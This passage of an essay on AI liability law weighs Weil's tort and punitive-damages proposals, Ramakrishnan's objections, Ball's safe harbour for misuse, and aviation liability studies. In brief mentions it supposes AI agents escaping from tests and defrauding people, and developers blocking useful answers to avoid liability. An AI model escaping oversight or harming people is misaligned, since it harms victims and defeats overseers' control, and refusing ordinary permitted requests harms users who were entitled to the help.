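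Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law. A court can find it negligent to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and it could find the same about releasing a model. Ramakrishnan found no suit in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that made this argument would give the jury a reason to ask why it released the model.

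Ramakrishnan's economic objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million and causes $60 million of harm that nobody knows how to prevent. Strict liability would keep it off the market, which is the right result unless the public also gets, say, $30 million of benefits that the developer isn't paid for. Weil answers that governments should subsidise those benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking particular useful answers. If a piece of code is usually harmless but occasionally helps a criminal, strict liability gives the developer a reason to refuse every request for it.

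The table of safety regimes showed that strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages to make developers pay in advance. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that a court would add them when a model causes a harm that the company can pay for and that is related to a risk too large to insure. The Hugging Face hack might qualify, because its losses were limited but agents that escape from a test could do much worse. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil also mentions compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

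In the example of the developer with $5 billion in assets, the expected harm is $2 billion, but under the basic regime the developer expects to pay only $50 million. Punitive damages for smaller accidents would have to make up the missing $1.95 billion. If there is an even chance of one such accident, the award would have to be $3.9 billion, which the company could pay. If the chance is one in ten, the award would have to be $19.5 billion, and the company would again go bankrupt long before it had paid. The method works only if warning accidents are common, and Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce them.

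Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and proposes basing punitive damages largely on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate a relationship that researchers do not yet understand well.

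Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law should have the leading role rather than only fill gaps until regulation arrives. But he concedes that it cannot deal with every effect of competition. A company that releases a more advanced model may push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and no court could reasonably make the first company pay for what the rivals then do.

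### Ball's safe harbour

Ball wants to protect developers from one large category of claims, those over other people's misuse of their models. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks it would make as little sense to hold a developer responsible for everything people do with an intelligent machine. He also expects lawyers to pursue the richest company rather than the most responsible one. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, he argues, Anthropic would be the easiest target. He accepts some liability, and thinks a developer should probably pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people.

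Under one proposal, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these organisations, which would audit them about once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In effect, the duty would apply to the developer's conduct between audits, and the date of any misuse would no longer matter.

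In the invented case, if misuse causes all 30 injuries, the safe harbour could be worth up to $60 million to the developer. If certification requires the $20 million of alignment training, the developer buys it and owes nothing more. Under ordinary liability it would also have bought the training, but would have owed $30 million for the remaining 15 injuries. Certification has the greatest effect where ordinary liability is weakest, for instance if deadlines or missing evidence had cut the saving from training below its cost.

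Another organisation could certify developers without requiring the training. Companies would then have a reason to choose it, and all 30 injuries would happen. Ball's safeguard is to let the commission cancel a careless organisation's licence, which would remove the protection from every company that organisation had certified. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax organisations, but it could also make officials reluctant to act, because companies that had done nothing wrong would lose their protection too.

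Ball's figures on the tort system do not fully support his proposed safe harbour. He reports that only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent in the US government's vaccine injury programme. But that programme compensates injured people, which a safe harbour by itself does not do. Victims could sue only the person who misused the model, who may be impossible to find or have no money. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball acknowledges that those who hope liability will create a "race to the top" on safety have a point.

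### Evidence from small aircraft

No published study appears to have measured how liability affects what AI developers spend on safety. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's parents sued, but the publicity around his death could explain that as well as any expected damages could. Ramakrishnan quotes a book on class actions reporting that several studies found lawsuits deter companies more through reputational harm than through the money at stake. If that is true of AI, a developer in the invented case stands to lose more than the $60 million, and a deadline that prevents a trial removes some of the reputational harm as well as the damages.

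The closest evidence on deadlines comes from small aircraft. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, a statute of repose that ended manufacturers' product liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats 18 years after delivery to the first buyer. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the cut-off to study how pilots and owners behave when they can no longer sue the maker.

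The manufacturer had built each plane long before the law changed and could do little to alter it afterwards, so any change in safety had to come from the people who owned and flew it. In a working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) sampled 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry and tracked their accidents from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes on either side of the age limit before and after the law, and then looked separately at planes that turned 18 in later years. In both comparisons, accidents fell by about 11 percent when liability ended. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test as if the law had passed in 1987. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 also showed a fall, but it was not statistically significant.

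The fall was about 13.6 percent in the published version, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Records of these habits existed only for planes that had crashed, so the researchers also looked at crashes that officials blamed on the weather alone, where the pilot's carelessness should not have affected who was in the sample.

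The finding suggests that more liability for the maker does not always mean fewer accidents. It applies only partly to AI, because a pilot can prevent many crashes and may die in one, while a user who asks a chatbot about a drug dose has much less control over whether the answer is right, and the victims of a cyberattack have no control. The closest parallel to the pilot is probably a company that runs a downloaded model, chooses its filters and knows it will have to pay if something goes wrong.

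The study also does not measure how liability affects manufacturers, because its method depends on their past safety decisions staying fixed. The developer of a hosted model can still improve it, so ending the developer's liability after a fixed time would remove a reason to improve the model.

Other research on the same industry suggests that heavy liability can make products less safe by making new ones expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new small planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built aircraft, which crash more often. If hosted AI models became expensive, users could likewise turn to older open-weight models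 that no developer monitors. Unlike an aircraft maker, though, a developer can retire an old hosted model for everyone at once.
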